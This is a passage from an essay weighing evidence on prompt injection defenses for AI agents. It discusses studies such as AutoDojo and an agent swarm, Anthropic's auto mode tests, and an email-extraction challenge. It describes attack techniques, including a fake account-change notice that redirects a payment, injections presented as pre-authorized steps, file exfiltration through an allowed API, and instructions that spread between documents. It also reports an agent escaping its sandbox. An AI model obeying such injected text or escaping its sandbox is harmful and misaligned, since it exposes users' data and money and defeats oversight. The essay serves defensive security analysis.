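Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or two other designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading untrusted text. An injection can't easily add a step to an existing plan, so their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They don't consider these designs a complete solution, because the designs suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. They suggest that a fairer test would use tasks where the agent has to read something before it knows what to do, such as "Do everything on my to-do list."

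The omission of CaMeL matters because Willison uses the paper to support the Rule of Two. All twelve defenses leave the agent's powers intact and depend on how a model responds to hostile text. Their failure supports restricting those powers, but it doesn't favor Meta's rule over CaMeL. If anything, the reason for skipping CaMeL is a point in its favor, at least on security. Many agents in AgentDojo read outside text, hold private data and can send messages, so under Meta's rule their security would depend on a person approving their actions.

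### Attackers who have to move first

In the Hacker News thread about Willison's post, QuadmasterXLII questioned whether attackers usually get to move second, because most people use an LLM for a task once or a few times and then change the prompt. An attacker hijacking such a task has to put a hostile document on the internet in advance and never sees how the system responds. An AI that takes orders at a drive-through, however, does the same job all day, so an attacker can keep experimenting.

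There is evidence that moving second matters. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, set LLM attackers against LLM defenders in 21 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time when only their first turn counted. The static results for GPT-5 Mini are consistent with this, since a static attack is roughly what an attacker who moves first can do. But moving first was not much of a handicap against Gemini, where the same static attack worked in 30% of cases with no defense and in 15–28% with most of the defenses.

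Nobody in the thread answered QuadmasterXLII directly. The best reply is probably that attackers can practice beforehand. A person's request may be new, but the email assistant that handles it is a product with many users, and an attacker can open an account and test attacks on it. The attack that reaches the victim is then fixed, but the attacker has already refined it through repeated attempts. Attacks can also carry over between systems. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained a jailbreak attacker that worked, without further tuning, on models it had not been trained against, though jailbreaks are not quite the same problem.

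Rehearsing an attack works best when the attacker can guess the user's request. "Summarize my new mail" is easier to guess than a long, unusual research question. The search attack tuned each text to one user task, and Nasr and colleagues don't report how well those texts worked on other tasks. Their figures may therefore overstate the danger for one-off requests to a model as resistant as GPT-5 Mini. The figures are a better guide to the danger for products that handle the same few requests for everyone.

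## Whether reliable defenses against prompt injection are close

Nasr and colleagues hoped that tougher testing would lead to reliable defenses, but Willison did not expect any soon. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, had stopped every prompt injection in an outside evaluation. Some of its staff made stronger claims. According to Willison, Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

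The hopeful view has some support. Training against attacks that keep changing has protected image classifiers, and developers have begun to do the same with LLMs. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-Red, which uses an attacking model to make the defending model more robust. Milad Nasr co-wrote the GPT-Red paper.

The best case for Willison's doubt is that the cause of prompt injection remains. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over. SQL has a grammar that lets a database distinguish commands from data, and ordinary language has no such grammar. Training can make a model follow injected instructions less often, but nobody has a way to guarantee that it never will.

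Anthropic doesn't claim such a guarantee. It writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It argues that several imperfect layers together let very little through, and that the realistic alternative is a person who approves almost everything.

### Auto mode and the 720 failed attacks

Auto mode checks an agent at two points. When Claude reads a web page, a file or a tool's output, a probe looks for attempts to hijack Claude and adds a warning to Claude's input if it finds one. When Claude then tries to act, a classifier compares the action with what the user wanted, and blocks it if it looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude can look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back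 to asking for approval.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or phished for passwords. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The attacks were not feeble. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the rival coding agent Codex with full access, 19.03% of them worked, and 5.83% still worked when Codex's own automatic review was on. (OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.)

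However, this was a static test by Nasr and colleagues' standard. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them against the newer models without adapting them to auto mode.

The test also could reveal little about what auto mode adds, because the models' training already stopped nearly all the attacks. With the safeguards off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, which would be about two successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models.

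Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be above zero. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But each scenario was run ten times, and runs of the same scenario are far from independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rate could be as high as 4%. These bounds apply only to the kind of attacks Trajectory Labs wrote, not to whatever an attacker might try after seeing them fail.

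Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never saw. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. The warning is fair for ordinary use, but real attackers also try to find failures.

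Layers are attractive because if 0.09% of attacks get past the model and the classifier misses 7% of those, only about one attack in 16,000 succeeds. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. An injection disguised as a routine part of the user's task might get past both, and an adaptive attacker would search for one that did.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

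In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and invited Hacker News readers to extract the secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a security prompt of about fifteen lines telling it never to reveal the file or obey commands in emails. Irarrázaval counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). When Willison (2026) wrote about the challenge in June, there had been 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secrets.

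These attackers could in principle adapt, and one sent 20 variations in four minutes. But Fiu did not reply to every email, so most attackers learned little from a failure, and Irarrázaval describes the attacks as mostly one-shot attempts. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. If he had unlimited credits, he would make the agent answer everyone, because each reply gives the attacker information.

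The volume of emails also made Fiu suspicious. Around the 500th, it wrote in its memory that they suggested a coordinated security exercise, and after a few hundred attacks it began skipping messages as probable injections. An assistant that receives one hostile email among hundreds of ordinary ones gets no such warning. Still, the failure of 6,000 attacks against a fifteen-line prompt is a big change from 2022, when one sentence was enough to hijack GPT-3.

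### Attackers who get feedback

Repeated attempts can make a prompt injection attack much more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's own figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. An adaptive attack tool succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A test that stopped after one attempt would therefore have made the model look far safer than it was. If attempts were independent, the success rate after a hundred would be about 99%, so some cases resisted however often the tool tried.

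The search attack in "The Attacker Moves Second" could use up to 800 queries and tune its text to one known user request. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less to work with. It does not know which defense the agent has or what the user will ask, and it sees only how many times each text worked, which a real thief could learn by counting the payments that arrive. An LLM reviews the earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. The attacker gets six rounds, and each text has to work across several requests.

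This weakened many of the ten defenses. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, a static attack never got past the filter PIGuard, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Against another filter, DataFilter, AutoDojo raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%.

In one case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker wants the money sent to them. The static version puts an obvious message to the AI assistant inside the bill, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of the message. AutoDojo's version is a bill with a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard finds no instruction to remove, and the agent pays the attacker.

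The danger was greatest when the user's request left the agent to take its actions from outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". On such requests, 54.2% of AutoDojo's attacks got past PIGuard, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. The main benchmark had only four such requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because a filter that looks for instructions can't help much when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions.

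Most of AutoDojo's targets are weaker than current models, and the stronger ones held up better. PIGuard let through only 4.6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with a defense called DRIFT, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 0.3% to 1.5%. AutoDojo is therefore much stronger evidence against the claims made for particular filters than against Anthropic's claim about its newest models.

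In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the older attacks had largely stopped working on newer models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people had written for an earlier public contest worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. So the researchers built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can test 20 texts per case, so the swarm can make up to 320 queries. The agents can also post notes to a shared whiteboard and look up the best attempts so far.

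The injections in the 100 cases have deliberately harmless goals. In one case, the user books a tutoring session, and the injection has to make the agent record a set of blood-pressure readings. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions from third parties, separately from whether it recognizes dangerous ones. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of cases in which the swarm found at least one text that worked.

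| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

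The top row matters most for Anthropic's claim. Anyone who had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have reported a perfect score, but a stronger attacker using about twice as many queries succeeded in a third of cases. A test with no successful attacks may therefore show only that the attacker was too weak, and attackers will have better models next year.

The swarm's results don't transfer directly to Claude Code. Kurakin and colleagues didn't test any Claude or GPT models, and they turned off the defenses that Gemini has outside the model. A model might also refuse to send a stranger a password even if it would record a blood-pressure reading. In a smaller experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash and those external defenses on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues had used. This version had only 25 queries and used a different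 attacking model, but its success rate was still far below the 100% that the earlier search reached on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that he could usually get auto mode to run malicious code. Willison (2026) later agreed that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the hostile site.

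### Restrictions that don't depend on the model

Willison prefers deterministic controls, and some of the companies that train the models recommend them too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a code repository containing text that tells a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. "Instructions alone are a weak defense," OpenAI writes, so other software should block the change, and the agent should have permission to propose code but not to merge it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the idea to ChatGPT. Among other restrictions, it limits browsing to cached pages so that a hijacked model can't send out private data in a live web request.

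Progent, the system that Narisetty and colleagues tested, tries to fit the restrictions to each task. An LLM reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the task needs, and ordinary software checks every call against it. The LLM can widen the policy as the agent reads more, so an attacker can try to manipulate those updates. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presented the hostile action as a routine step the user had already authorized.

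Across three simulated workplaces, a standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defense and 4.2% with Progent, while the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time against Progent. Narisetty and colleagues think the adaptive attack's milder wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. They used one handwritten attack and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind. Ma and colleagues ran a harder test with AutoDojo, which revised its attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, those attacks still succeeded in only 7.7% of cases against Progent, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent.

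These defenses make agents less useful. In Narisetty and colleagues' study, the agent's task completion rate under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many LLM calls. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo's fairly simple tasks. On a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, two models using Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks, down from 47% and 37% without it.

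CaMeL was the most effective defense overall in the AutoDojo tests, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. A newer system, ROPE, blocks a sensitive action if its details came from outside text and not from the user. It kept successful attacks rare while lowering usefulness by no more than seven points on AgentDojo, and on the harder tasks it reduced usefulness much less than Progent did. Some of the researchers who built AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

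Deterministic controls can also have holes. In January 2026 researchers found one in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could connect only to approved sites, but these included Anthropic's API, so an injection could make it upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Superhuman had made much the same mistake with Google Forms. Claude's web tool leaked private details through links until July. Willison reported that in the same month an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a package server and attacked the company Hugging Face. Nobody had injected instructions into that agent, but a hijacked agent could use the same kind of flaw to escape.

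The advantage of these controls is that once someone finds a hole, closing it can stop the attack however it is worded. Anthropic did this when it stopped its web tool from following links on the pages it fetched. Microsoft had a harder problem with Copilot in Word. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot alter the user's draft and copy them into it, so that they spread from file to file. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before he published, but Willison wrote that no fix covered the whole class of attack.

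### How Willison's view moved, and the missing disaster

In March 2026, Willison was unconvinced by any protection against prompt injection that relied on AI. By June he had conceded that the labs' training appeared to make attacks "much harder to pull off", which matched his own experience. But he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attacks didn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too.

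Anthropic's August figures changed Willison's mind about how often attacks succeed, but not about what a developer should do. He asked for independent confirmation and described an attack that he didn't see how auto mode could stop. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to use a second package, which steals data, to fetch some files before running the tests. A careful developer might follow those instructions too.

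Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year. The Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, after NASA had grown used to ignoring safety rules because nothing had gone wrong. Willison argued that people run coding agents with almost complete control of their computers and feel safer each time nothing happens. The worst version would be a worm that adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it never happens.

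With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the disaster Willison predicted appears not to have come this time either. The July incidents at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute don't count, because the agents that went astray were not following an attacker's instructions. In August Willison wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. If it hasn't happened by then, that will be only mild evidence that attacks are harder or less rewarding than he thought, because under his theory a long quiet period comes before the disaster.

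### A test that could settle it

An obvious experiment would be to run something like Kurakin and colleagues' swarm against Claude Code with auto mode on. Researchers independent of Anthropic would need a copy of the complete product, knowledge of its design and feedback after every attempt. The attacking model should be at least as capable as the model it attacks. The attacks should have harmful goals, such as stealing a password, and many of the tasks should let outside text determine what the agent does, since the filters did worst on those. The researchers would also need to count the ordinary tasks the agent completes, because a system could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

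They should report how the attack success rate changes as the number of attempts per case grows, perhaps from 10 to 10,000. If it keeps climbing, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, Willison is right about current defenses. If it stays near zero, even when a stronger attacking model comes out, his doubt becomes much harder to defend. Even that result would not provide the kind of guarantee that a blocked network connection does, so he could still reasonably refuse to let such an agent do anything irreversible.
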